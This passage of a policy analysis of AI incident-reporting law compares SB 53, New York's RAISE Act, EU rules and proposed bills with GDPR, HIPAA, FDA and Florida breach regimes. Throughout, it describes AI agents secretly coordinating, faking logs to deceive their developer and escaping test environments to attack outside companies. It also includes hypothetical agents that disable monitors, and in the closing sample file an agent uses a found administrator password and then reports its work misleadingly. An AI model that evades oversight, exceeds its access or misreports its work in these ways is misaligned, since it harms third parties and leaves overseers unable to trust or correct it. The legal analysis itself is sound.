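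This argument is somewhat persuasive for the escape but much less so for the logs. Testing whether a model can hide from the owner of a target network is different from testing whether it will hide from the people running the test. Neither KQED nor Mission Local mentions any instruction to deceive OpenAI. The best evidence would be a test plan written before the run. OpenAI could rely on the exclusion if the plan listed evading its own monitors among the things to measure. If the plan listed only break-ins at simulated targets, claiming the exclusion would require OpenAI to redefine the test's purpose after seeing the result.

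The word "context" in the exclusion also helps OpenAI a little. The agents attacked Hugging Face far outside the test, but they exchanged their secret messages inside OpenAI's systems, so a lawyer could argue that any deception stayed within the context of an evaluation. OpenAI would still have to show that it had designed the evaluation to elicit that deception.

OpenAI has a better defence under the final condition, which requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents were looking for information about a test, and Hugging Face stopped them without help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity, so its ability to hack was already known.

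On the other side, OpenAI had learned that hundreds of its agents could coordinate in secret, get past the barriers around them and attack a real company without being asked to. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed a need for better alignment, stronger protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests. That statement is hard to reconcile with a claim that the estimated risk has not changed. But the increase has to be material and concern a catastrophe on the statutory scale, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this one met those conditions.

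LawAI considers it possible that the breach met one or more elements of the branch, but much less clear that it met them all, which seems right. The catastrophic-risk condition is therefore a reasonable ground for not reporting this incident, although the evaluation exclusion is a weak one. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but less obvious than his brief remark suggested.

The remark at the hearing also came 16 days before METR published its findings on 26 August. Some of the story was already public by then. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) reports that two OpenAI employees described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they revealed how the models had used message boards to work together.

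A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address the faked logs. Cal OES's view is also not final, because the Attorney General is the one who seeks penalties under the act. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

### The same facts in New York and the EU

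If New York's RAISE Act had applied in July 2026, the attack would not have met any of the three harm branches, for the same reasons. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a scope for the act that would presumably include a model as widely used as Sol.

New York's law differs from California's in how sure the developer has to be. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a New York State Senate press release from one of the act's sponsors, presents New York's law as an improvement because developers must report whenever they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This standard does not change how severe an incident must be, but it does make it harder to close a doubtful case without reporting it. OpenAI would have had to show that the known facts could not reasonably support a belief that catastrophic risk had materially increased, which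 would have been uncomfortable to argue after the attack.

If OpenAI had enough facts on 20 July, its report would have been due in New York on 23 July. California's deadline would have been 4 August, or earlier if the irregular activity in May was part of the same incident and "discovering" means first noticing it. New York's report would also have covered whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, since the state's reporting mechanism must include a question about this, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

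GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities but does not say when, so its account does not show whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own models, the deadline was 25 July.

Küsters, an expert at the think tank CEP, points to the gap in the EU rules for unreleased models. The point is weaker for this attack because Sol was also involved. If the other model had acted alone, it could have mattered whether OpenAI planned to release it. KQED quotes OpenAI calling it a "pre-release model", while Diario TI describes an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If Diario TI is right, OpenAI would have a stronger claim that it was not the model's provider.

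### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during its own tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces the breaches to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The public therefore learned of the earliest tests at least three months after they took place.

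Again, nobody was killed or injured, so only the deception branch could apply. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the models broke out of their test environments. But if the misconfiguration left a way out, they may not have needed to subvert any control, let alone deceive Anthropic about it. Unless Anthropic found something like the faked logs, it had a stronger case than OpenAI for not reporting in California.

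This result is strange because, below the level of injury or mass harm, SB 53 considers only a model's conduct towards its own developer, not the number of victims. Anthropic's models entered three organisations and OpenAI's are known to have entered one, but Mission Local reports that the law did not cover Anthropic's incidents either.

In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Access alone injures nobody, so the harm branches do not apply, and the deception branch would again depend on whether the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI. The state acts do not count a loss of privacy as harm, even though a health portal may hold records that patients want to keep private.

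The EU rules might reach further. If the access amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI, as a signatory of the Code, may have owed the AI Office a report within five days of learning of its model's involvement. The American acts and Article 55 direct reports to their own authorities, so none of them would ordinarily have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. A government or company that an agent has broken into has to discover the breach itself, rely on the developer to disclose it voluntarily, or hope that another law requires notice.

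### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Several proposals would lower the threshold, and the attack on Hugging Face helps to compare them. The most detailed is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the U.S. House in June, before the attack. It would require developers of models designated by the Secretary of Commerce to report any event on the bill's list within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred.

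The list begins with behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, circumvent safeguards or get unauthorised access to systems. Such behaviour counts even if the model fails and nobody is harmed. The agents' conduct fits nearly all of this description.

Moran's bill also has an evaluation exclusion, but it sets more conditions than California's. The developer would have to show all of the following:

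1. An evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was the only thing that elicited it.
2. The model was not in production deployment.
3. The behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment.

OpenAI would have its strongest case on the first condition. The bill lists unauthorised access to systems as a reportable behaviour, and a hacking test is designed to elicit that, but this test was not designed to elicit secret messages to other agents or false logs. The second condition is ambiguous because it could refer to the model in general or only to the copy under test. On the general reading, OpenAI would not meet it if Sol was already on sale. The third condition would be the hardest to meet, because OpenAI would need evidence that agents which had just attacked a real company would behave well in ordinary use. The exclusion would almost certainly not apply, and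 OpenAI would have had to report by 27 July.

The bill also has a near-miss clause, which applies when a listed incident was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but only luck or the conduct of someone other than the developer prevented it. If Hugging Face had blocked the agents at the outset, this clause could still have required a report, provided that a successful break-in would have posed a serious enough risk. AISI's incident the same month, in which an outside reviewer rejected an agent's malicious code, is close to the situation the drafters had in mind. But AISI is a government evaluator, so any duty to report would have fallen on the developers once they knew about the incident.

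The near-miss clause adds little in the actual attack, because the first item on the list already covers attempts. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents before the hack. If the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May included attempts to get round its controls, the bill would have required a report about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill also makes some dangerous capabilities reportable in themselves, so Sol's skill at hacking might have had to be reported even earlier.

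The bill has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Moran would have to reintroduce it.

### The proposals from GovAI, OpenAI and New York

GovAI, a research organisation, published its brief on 18 September. Two of the brief's seven recommendations concern the reporting threshold. One would extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and the other to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

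In the United States, the near-miss recommendation would matter most for the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 already covers a death that an unreleased model causes on its developer's own servers. The attack fell below the threshold mostly because nobody was injured, so it would still fall outside the three harm branches if a legislature extended the law to training and evaluation but kept the injury requirement. In the EU, the second recommendation matters more because the doubt there concerns unreleased models. A legislature that followed GovAI's recommendations would still have to decide how serious a near miss must be to require a report.

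In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI made its own request, asking California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits that definition well, which is unsurprising because OpenAI wrote the proposal a month after the attack.

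Other incidents fit less well. An agent that lies to its developer about its logs does not affect a third party. An agent that destroys a hospital's data without reading it arguably compromises no confidential information. The request is also for monitoring, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as going beyond reporting. The drafting would determine whether a developer had to tell the state what its monitors had found.

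California's legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). That left legislators ten days to act on OpenAI's request. The reporting rules were unchanged in late 2026. OpenAI had opposed Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the attack.

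In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second RAISE Act at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that developers would have to notify the state within 72 hours if a model's risk or its ability to automate research increased significantly. The bill would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they had no public product. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports a maximum fine of $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

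A duty to report increases in risk, rather than incidents, would have required OpenAI to consider what the attack revealed about its models, even though no one was injured. The company would probably have had to report. But "significant" is as open to argument as "materially" is now. The bill had not passed by early November, and its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January because New York's two-year legislative term ends in December.

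The table assumes that each reporting period started on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Would OpenAI have had to report? | What the answer depends on | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Probably not | Whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | 4 August, if reportable |
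| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Doubtful, but likelier than in California | The same condition, with reasonable belief enough | 23 July, if reportable |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to signatories | Yes, on the broader reading | Whether a serious cybersecurity breach counts without further harm | 25 July |
| Moran's bill | Introduced in June; not law | Yes | Whether OpenAI could meet all three conditions of the exclusion | 27 July |
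| GovAI's brief | Recommendation only | Yes, if a law adopted it in full | How the law defined a near miss | Depends on the law |
| OpenAI's request to California | Not adopted | Unclear; it would have had to monitor for such conduct | Whether the duty to monitor came with a duty to report | Not specified |
| New York, RAISE Act 2.0 | Introduced in October; not law | Probably | Whether the attack revealed a significant increase in risk | 23 July |

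### The dispute over reporting volume

The main objection to wider thresholds is that they would produce a flood of low-value reports. The first category in Moran's bill, for example, has no minimum severity, so an agent's attempt to get around a minor safeguard while fixing a spreadsheet would in principle be reportable within a week.

A developer with two cases of log tampering a day, as in the previous section's example, would have about 500 reportable events in a year of 250 working days. Five such developers would send the Commerce Department 2,500 reports a year about this one kind of misbehaviour, and a report of the next incident like the Hugging Face attack might be among them. These figures are invented, but frontier developers do use agents on a large scale.

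Wider duties also cost money. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could create a regulatory "moat", because established companies can afford the extra staff and technology more easily than newcomers. His objection mostly concerns monitoring. Writing a short report about an incident the company has already found costs much less, although legal advice on whether to send it may still be expensive.

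Supporters of wider thresholds can point out that few incidents meet the current ones. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs California's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Ziosi and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to SB 53, say California still has work to do, including getting the government enough information on serious incidents.

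The number of reports also depends on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face involved 700 agents and thousands of actions, but it would have produced a single report with updates. Similarly, a developer with 500 cases of log tampering could file one report describing the pattern. An authority would surely want to know that a company's agents falsify their logs twice a day, but it would not want to read 500 separate reports about it.

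The usual reply is to grade reports by severity, which Moran's bill does to some extent. The Secretary must require faster reports of any activity that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and must inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving one. For other reports, the limit is 30 days. Moran's press release, reproduced in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, suggests that the 48-hour limit would always apply to evidence of a model improving itself. Under the bill's text, it applies only if the risk is imminent or ongoing.

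A fuller system might require companies to file an individual report within days when an agent enters someone else's systems, and to submit quarterly counts of deception that staff caught internally. Companies could report other incidents voluntarily. Wei and Heim list uses of incident data beyond emergency response, such as evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurers. For both, a count of minor failures may be more useful than a detailed account of one disaster.

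A developer would still have discretion under grading, because it would normally choose the grade. OpenAI could have put the attack on Hugging Face in the top category, or described it as an evaluation that went wrong and entered it in the quarterly table. But an official who read in that table that the event involved 700 agents and an outside company could ask why the attack was listed there. Under the present thresholds, a developer that classifies an event too low sends the authority nothing.

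## How self-assessed exemptions work in data protection, health care and medical devices

Other industries had to decide which of their own incidents to report long before AI laws existed. A hospital that emails a patient's file to the wrong address must decide whether the law requires it to notify anyone, and so must the maker of an insulin pump that stops working. The EU's data protection law, the US health privacy rule, the US rule on medical devices and Florida's data breach law all let the organisation decide but require it to justify a decision not to notify. Wallace and Burnett, in *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem*, suggest rules of this kind as a comparison for companies classifying AI incidents, though their white paper comes from a firm that sells incident-management software.

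### The GDPR's record of every breach

Article 33 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. The organisation is exempt only if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's "rights and freedoms" at risk.

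Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, stresses that organisations must document even the breaches they are exempt from notifying. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedial action, and allow the authority to verify compliance. Article 33 does not list the organisation's reasoning among the required contents, but if the facts are ambiguous, an authority can hardly verify that a risk was unlikely without knowing why the organisation thought so.

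Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforced both duties in 2020, when it fined Twitter for notifying a breach late and documenting it poorly. Twitter had notified the breach itself, so the regulator knew there was a file to inspect. The case is good evidence that an authority will punish a bad record, but it gives little indication of whether an authority would find the record of a breach that nobody had notified.

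The EU may soon narrow the duty to notify. LexBlog (2025) compares the present text with a European Commission proposal under which organisations would notify the authority only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk", and would have 96 hours to do so. The EU's two data protection bodies support both changes, with some amendments, according to Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes to European digital regulation* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that it keeps the higher threshold and the longer deadline. But talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree their own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains. In early November 2026 the old threshold therefore still applied.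 (This proposal is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, although both go by the name Digital Omnibus.)

The new wording would also change the outcome in cases of doubt. Suppose a shop loses a list of customers' home addresses and cannot tell whether anyone has found it. Today the shop has to notify the authority, because it cannot show that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal it probably would not have to, because it has no grounds to call a high risk likely. The authority would depend more on the shop's internal record. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, warns more generally that removing documentation duties may make violations harder to prove.

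### HIPAA's presumption of a breach

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, puts the burden of proof on the organisation more explicitly. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, presumes that any use or disclosure of health information that the privacy rules forbid is a breach. There are a few narrow exclusions, such as an employee's good-faith mistake that goes no further. Otherwise a hospital or insurer can escape the duty to notify only if it demonstrates a "low probability" that the information has been compromised. It must assess at least four factors:

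1. what the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patients;
2. who used or received it;
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
4. how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

Suppose a hospital emails the test results of 40 patients to a doctor at an unrelated clinic. The results are sensitive and include names, which counts against the hospital. But the doctor has to follow the same privacy rules, the clinic's logs show that she never opened the attachment, and she confirms in writing that she has deleted it. The hospital can reasonably conclude that the probability of compromise is low.

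If an employee had instead left an unencrypted memory stick containing the results on a bus, the hospital would not know who had it or whether anyone had read the results. Even without evidence of harm, the hospital would have to notify the patients, because it could not demonstrate a low probability of compromise. Under a presumption like this, an organisation gains nothing by failing to investigate.

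A slow investigation can postpone the deadline under the New York and Illinois AI laws. HIPAA also addresses this problem, because its deadline runs from the first day that the organisation knew of the breach, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". Any employee's or agent's knowledge counts, except that of the person who committed the breach. The state AI laws leave it unclear whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

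The original rule, which took effect in September 2009, did not include this presumption. It treated an event as a breach only if the event posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual", as quoted by the vendor IDX. The government replaced this harm threshold in 2013. Lisa Gallagher, who wrote about the change for the health technology association HIMSS, said the aim was to make the assessment more objective, because harm to an individual is "pretty subjective", according to an AAPC trade newsletter.

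The new test is only relatively objective, because the rule does not define "low probability". But whether someone opened a file is a more factual question than whether opening it will damage a patient's reputation. In 2025, California's legislators moved in the opposite direction by adding "materially increased catastrophic risk" to a deception test that had been mostly factual.

HIPAA also already uses the kind of graded reporting that some people propose for AI. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the organisation must notify the Department of Health and Human Services when it notifies the patients, no later than 60 days after discovery. It can log smaller breaches and report them together within 60 days of the end of the calendar year. But the log covers only events that count as breaches. If the hospital decides that the misdirected email was not a breach, it keeps the assessment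 in its own files, for six years according to *Breach Risk Assessment*, a guide from the compliance vendor D3Rx.

### The FDA's files on unreported events

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) normally gives a manufacturer 30 days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any information which reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury". It would therefore probably have to report a ventilator that switches itself off during a maintenance check. The AI laws have no equivalent requirement for near misses of this kind.

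A manufacturer need not report if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgment to reasonably conclude that the device played no part in the harm or that a recurrence would probably not be dangerous. Under the rule, qualified people include physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers. The manufacturer must keep the information that the qualified person used.

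The manufacturer must also keep files containing "all documentation of your deliberations and decision making processes" on whether an event was reportable, according to the eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*. It must keep each file for two years from the event or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, which means 12 years for an implant designed to last that long. FDA staff may read, copy and verify the files at all reasonable times.

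Manufacturers must also have a written, standardised procedure for deciding what is reportable, which makes it harder to devise a test after an event to justify not reporting it. The FDA's inspection guide *Medical Device Reporting* directs inspectors to check both the procedure and the files. Conference slides published by FDAnews state that the agency frequently cites manufacturers for inadequate written procedures, but the slides give no figures.

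If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital also has to report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. The FDA will therefore know about the death even if the manufacturer decides not to report it. Nobody has a comparable duty when an AI agent misbehaves on its developer's own servers.

### Six million summary reports

The FDA can also exempt a manufacturer from reporting each event individually. Its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which ran from 1997 to June 2019, allowed some manufacturers to send quarterly summaries of well-understood problems with particular devices. FDA's *MDR Data Files* reports that the programme produced over six million records from 1999 onwards. The agency's public database gained about 7.7 million device records between 1999 and 2018, judging by the sizes of its yearly files. Both totals count some events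 more than once, but the summaries clearly covered a large share of all reported device problems.

The public could not see these summaries before 2019 because, according to the FDA, manufacturers had submitted them in a format that did not fit the public database. In 2017 the agency began to require a companion report for the database with the total number of events in each summary. The programme excluded deaths, apart from certain heart valve cases. The FDA had the data throughout, so the programme mostly failed doctors and patients, who could have searched the public database for a device and found far fewer problems than the agency knew about.

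The programme's problems could recur under proposals to let AI developers report minor incidents in a quarterly table. Some manufacturers kept including ineligible events in their summaries. The FDA could catch this because it received the summaries, and it revoked some of these manufacturers' exemptions. Regulators would need to check a quarterly table of AI incidents in the same way, and publishing the totals from the start would avoid another long gap in public access.

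### Florida's written determination

Florida's data breach law is the only one of the four that requires companies to send their justification to the authorities without being asked. Under the text published by the Florida Senate, a company must tell people in the state when someone has accessed their personal information without authorisation. It need not do so if it investigates, consults the relevant law enforcement agencies and reasonably determines that the breach has not caused, and probably won't cause, identity theft or other financial harm. It must put this determination in writing, keep it for at least five years and send it to the state's Department of Legal Affairs within 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine still listed the rule in July 2026.

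The determination excuses the company only from telling the people affected. If the breach affects 500 or more people in Florida, the company still has to notify the state. For a smaller breach, such as one affecting 200 customers, the company has to tell the state only if it decides not to tell the customers, in which case it must send the state its reasons.

A company that breaks these duties faces a penalty of $1,000 a day for the first 30 days and $50,000 for each further period of 30 days or part of one, up to 180 days. If it sent the determination 100 days late, it could owe $180,000, made up of $30,000 for the first 30 days and $150,000 for the three periods after that. The maximum is $500,000 per breach.

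However, Florida's exemption defines harm narrowly, as financial harm. If someone steals a clinic's list of psychiatric patients and reads it out of curiosity, the patients may suffer badly without losing any money. The clinic could then argue that Florida's law doesn't require it to tell them, though HIPAA probably still would.

### Who bears the burden when evidence is missing

| Rule | Default position | Standard of proof for not notifying | Record required | Retention period | Does the regulator see the record unasked? |
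|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Notify the authority | A risk to people's rights and freedoms is unlikely | Facts, effects and remedial action for every breach | None fixed in Article 33 | No |
| HIPAA | Presume a breach; notify patients and the government | The organisation demonstrates a low probability of compromise | Evidence to meet the burden of proof, usually a written four-factor assessment | Six years | No |
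| FDA device rule | Report if the information reasonably suggests a reportable event | A qualified person could reasonably conclude that the event was not reportable | The deliberations behind the decision and the information used | Two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer | No, but inspectors may read it |
| Florida | Notify the people affected | The company reasonably determines, after investigating and consulting the police, that financial harm is unlikely | Written determination | At least five years | Yes, within 30 days |

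The default matters most when the evidence is incomplete. If the developer in the logging case had deleted the agent's reasoning trace, nobody could tell whether the agent disabled the logging tool to escape monitoring or to finish the task faster. Under California's law, the deception must "demonstrate" a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the missing trace would help the developer justify not reporting. Under a HIPAA-style presumption, the developer would have to report because it could not show that the agent's motive was harmless. The presumption would also give the developer a good reason to preserve traces in the future.

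A presumption needs a clear trigger, or every software bug would require a legal assessment. HIPAA's trigger is a disclosure that its privacy rules forbid. An AI law could list acts that engineers can identify without knowing why the model did them, such as disabling a monitor without permission or writing a false log entry. The developer could then rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the agent was following a faulty instruction to switch the monitor off.

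The drawback is more paperwork and more reports, many of them about trivial events. But the volume could be manageable by the standards of other industries. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, about 800 times the 2,500 in the previous section's example of five developers reporting every case of log tampering. A small state office could not read two million reports, but it could probably process a HIPAA-style annual log.

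Florida's approach has a different drawback. Sending every determination to the state removes the need to guess which files exist, but this helps mainly if an official reads them. If developers produced thousands of near-identical determinations, officials might give each one a few seconds. Even an unread file has some value, though, because it is a dated record of the company's reasons, made before anyone knows how the event will turn out.

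### Measuring what organisations fail to report

It is hard to know how often organisations abuse these exemptions, because most of the justifications stay in files that regulators see only when they ask. The FDA requires detailed records and has received millions of reports, but it still warns that no one can calculate the rate of device problems from those reports, partly because some events go unreported and partly because it does not know how often people use each device.

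Regulators can sometimes estimate how many incidents go unreported, as in aviation. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer (2015), who estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most of these reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

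Overlapping sources make under-reporting easier to measure. Suppose hospitals independently record 50 failures of a device, and the manufacturer has reported 40 of them. If the hospitals' 50 cases are typical, the manufacturer reports about 80% of failures. The method fails if both sources miss the same events, such as minor faults.

Customers and researchers could provide a second source of information about incidents involving AI models on public sale, but for internal use the developer's own list is usually the only source. If a regulator received no reports of log tampering inside a company, it could not tell whether the company had no cases or had closed 50 without reporting them.

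### What carries over to AI models

The parts of these rules that govern how an organisation behaves would transfer easily to AI because they don't depend on the type of product. A developer could write its review procedure before an incident, name the person who made the judgment, keep a record of its deliberations and treat any employee's knowledge as its own.

The tests transfer less well to AI incidents, because they mostly concern facts that an investigator can establish. A hospital that loses a laptop can usually list the patients whose records were on it and compare the total with the threshold of 500. A forensic examination may show whether anyone opened the files. Investigators can also count how many logs an agent falsified, but the state AI laws make the reporting decision depend on what the incident shows about catastrophic risk. To decide that, staff must judge the model's disposition,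 meaning what it tends to do across many situations, including ones nobody has observed, and they can only infer this from its behaviour.

The FDA's recurrence test comes closest to this kind of prediction, since it concerns what would happen if a malfunction occurred again. But a biomedical engineer can often reproduce a fault on a bench, find the broken part and estimate when it will fail again, while developers have no equally dependable way to find out why an agent lied. The FDA can also rely on members of recognised professions to make the judgment, but no established profession certifies people to assess whether a model's deception is dangerous.

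An AI rule that copied the FDA's word "likely" would also exempt the events that frontier AI laws exist to prevent. If an agent's behaviour creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 50,000 people, the disaster is very unlikely, but the expected toll is five deaths. An AI version of the test would have to account for the size of the harm as well as its probability, even though developers can rarely estimate either with much confidence.

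HIPAA's fourth factor, mitigation, is also harder to show for a model. Deleting the misdirected email removes most of the danger, but shutting down the agent that falsified its logs stops only one session, and the same model may be running in thousands of others. To claim that it had reduced the risk, the developer would need evidence that it had changed the model's behaviour or that its monitoring would catch the next attempt.

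## Writing and keeping the record of a decision not to report

The FDA requires device manufacturers to keep a record of their reasons for not reporting an event, and the GDPR requires organisations to document even the breaches they don't have to report. The AI laws have no equally clear rule. The Californian and New York reporting provisions don't prohibit a developer from deleting an incident file immediately after closing it.

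### What developers must keep

The only retention period in California's SB 53 applies to redactions. A developer that redacts part of a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, must keep the redacted text for five years. New York copied that rule into the RAISE Act. Neither act sets a retention period for notes on an incident, whether or not the developer reported it.

Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier text of the act that went further, requiring large developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. These records would have preserved the measurements behind many decisions not to report, though not the decisions themselves. According to Mondaq, the amendment that replaced this text became law on 27 March 2026.

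DIGIT could add to the present duties, since the act lets it make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident. A private file is neither a report nor a publication, so a rule on keeping such files would probably have to rest on DIGIT's general power to implement the act. The current guidance, as National Law Review and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describe it, covers deadlines and filing. The National Law Review guide adds its own advice to document a conclusion that an event doesn't qualify.

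DIGIT's parent department is more demanding about the cybersecurity risk assessments that financial companies must carry out, and it issued a letter on them in September 2026. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026) lists documentation among the letter's five topics and predicts that examiners will use the letter as their standard. The letter doesn't govern AI incident files, but DIGIT's staff may well bring similar expectations to them.

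The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that the Illinois law adds independent compliance audits. An auditor could hardly test whether a developer reports what it should without seeing some of the events it chose not to report. The audits are therefore a practical reason to keep records, but the law may also require them. A developer should check the act and any audit rules for such a duty before assuming that Illinois is as lenient as California.

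In the EU, the duty in Article 55(1)(c) to "keep track of, document and report" concerns serious incidents, so read literally it does not cover events the provider has judged not to be serious. But a provider might find it hard to show that it keeps track of serious incidents without a list of the events it considered.

The Code of Practice goes further for its signatories. The Future of Life Institute summarises Commitment 9 as requiring them to keep all related documentation for at least five years. This may cover only files on serious incidents, but it is safer to keep notes on suspicious events too, because Commitment 9 also requires signatories to look for incidents and those notes are records of that search.

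Under Commitment 10, the Code's general documentation rule, signatories keep track of key decisions in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so they can show the AI Office how they followed the safety chapter. Although the rule does not mention decisions not to report, a finding that an agent's deception leaves the risk unchanged is plainly part of risk assessment. Commitment 10 is probably the best textual basis in any of these regimes for a duty to record a decision not to report.

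| Rule | What the developer must keep | Does it cover events judged below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | No |
| DIGIT guidance | No record of unreported events among the points on deadlines and filing | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | To be checked in the act and any audit rules | Unconfirmed, but auditors will probably want to see such records |
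| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Not on a literal reading |
| Code, Commitment 9 | Documentation related to tracking and reporting incidents, for at least five years | Unclear, but arguably yes |
| Code, Commitment 10 | Key decisions in assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Probably, if the decision depends on such an assessment |

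A large frontier developer can also create a documentation duty for itself through its own safety framework, because California and New York can fine it for not following that framework. If the framework requires a written assessment of every suspected incident, a missing assessment is a violation even when the decision not to report was right.

This gives companies a reason to promise little. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, whose latest entries date from October 2025, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although OpenAI told the institute it had internal incident protocols with escalation thresholds.

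### What to write down

The record should let someone who wasn't there follow the decision and find any point where they disagree. It is also useful inside the company because incident information can help prevent repeat accidents, which Wei and Heim count among its main uses. A full file on every software bug would waste time, so a one-line entry is enough when the law clearly doesn't cover an event. A case in which an agent has hidden something from its developer warrants a full file.

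The account of the event needs to record both when things happened and when staff learned of them, because deadlines in New York and Illinois depend on when staff learned. It should also separate what the system logs show from what the agent wrote about itself.

The file should identify the exact version of the model, not just its public name, because an internal version may have different training and fewer filters than the one on sale. In the EU, it also matters whether the two versions share a pre-training run. The file should list the safeguards that were running, including any that failed to detect the event.

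The record should give the evidence for and against each legal element, even though one missing element is enough to make an event unreportable. Lawyers may be tempted to stop at the first missing element, but that element can be met later, as when stolen weights lead to an injury. The company will then want to know what it had established about the others.

A capability score should come with its date, the number of attempts, the uncertainty range, and an account of how the test differed from the event. Anyone who disagreed with the decision should state their objection in their own words. The file should state who made the decision, when, and whether they had a stake in the outcome, such as a product launch the following month.

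Finally, the decision needs conditions for reopening it, and someone has to watch for each one. "New information" is too vague a condition because nobody will know when it has been met.

### A sample file

In this invented case, a company asks a coding agent to repair a failed software build. The agent has no access to the build server, finds an administrator's password in an old file and logs in. It repairs the build and nobody is hurt, but it reports success without mentioning the password.

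| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| What happened | Tuesday 8 June 2027. 14:10: agent finds the password. 14:12 to 14:53: uses it on the build server, changes one setting and restarts one service. 14:55: writes "access problem resolved". |
| When staff learned of it | 9 June, 09:20: alert about an unexpected login. 10 June, 16:00: investigators finish reading the transcript and server logs. |
| Model | Internal version, from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in the EU. Cyber filters off. No internet access. |
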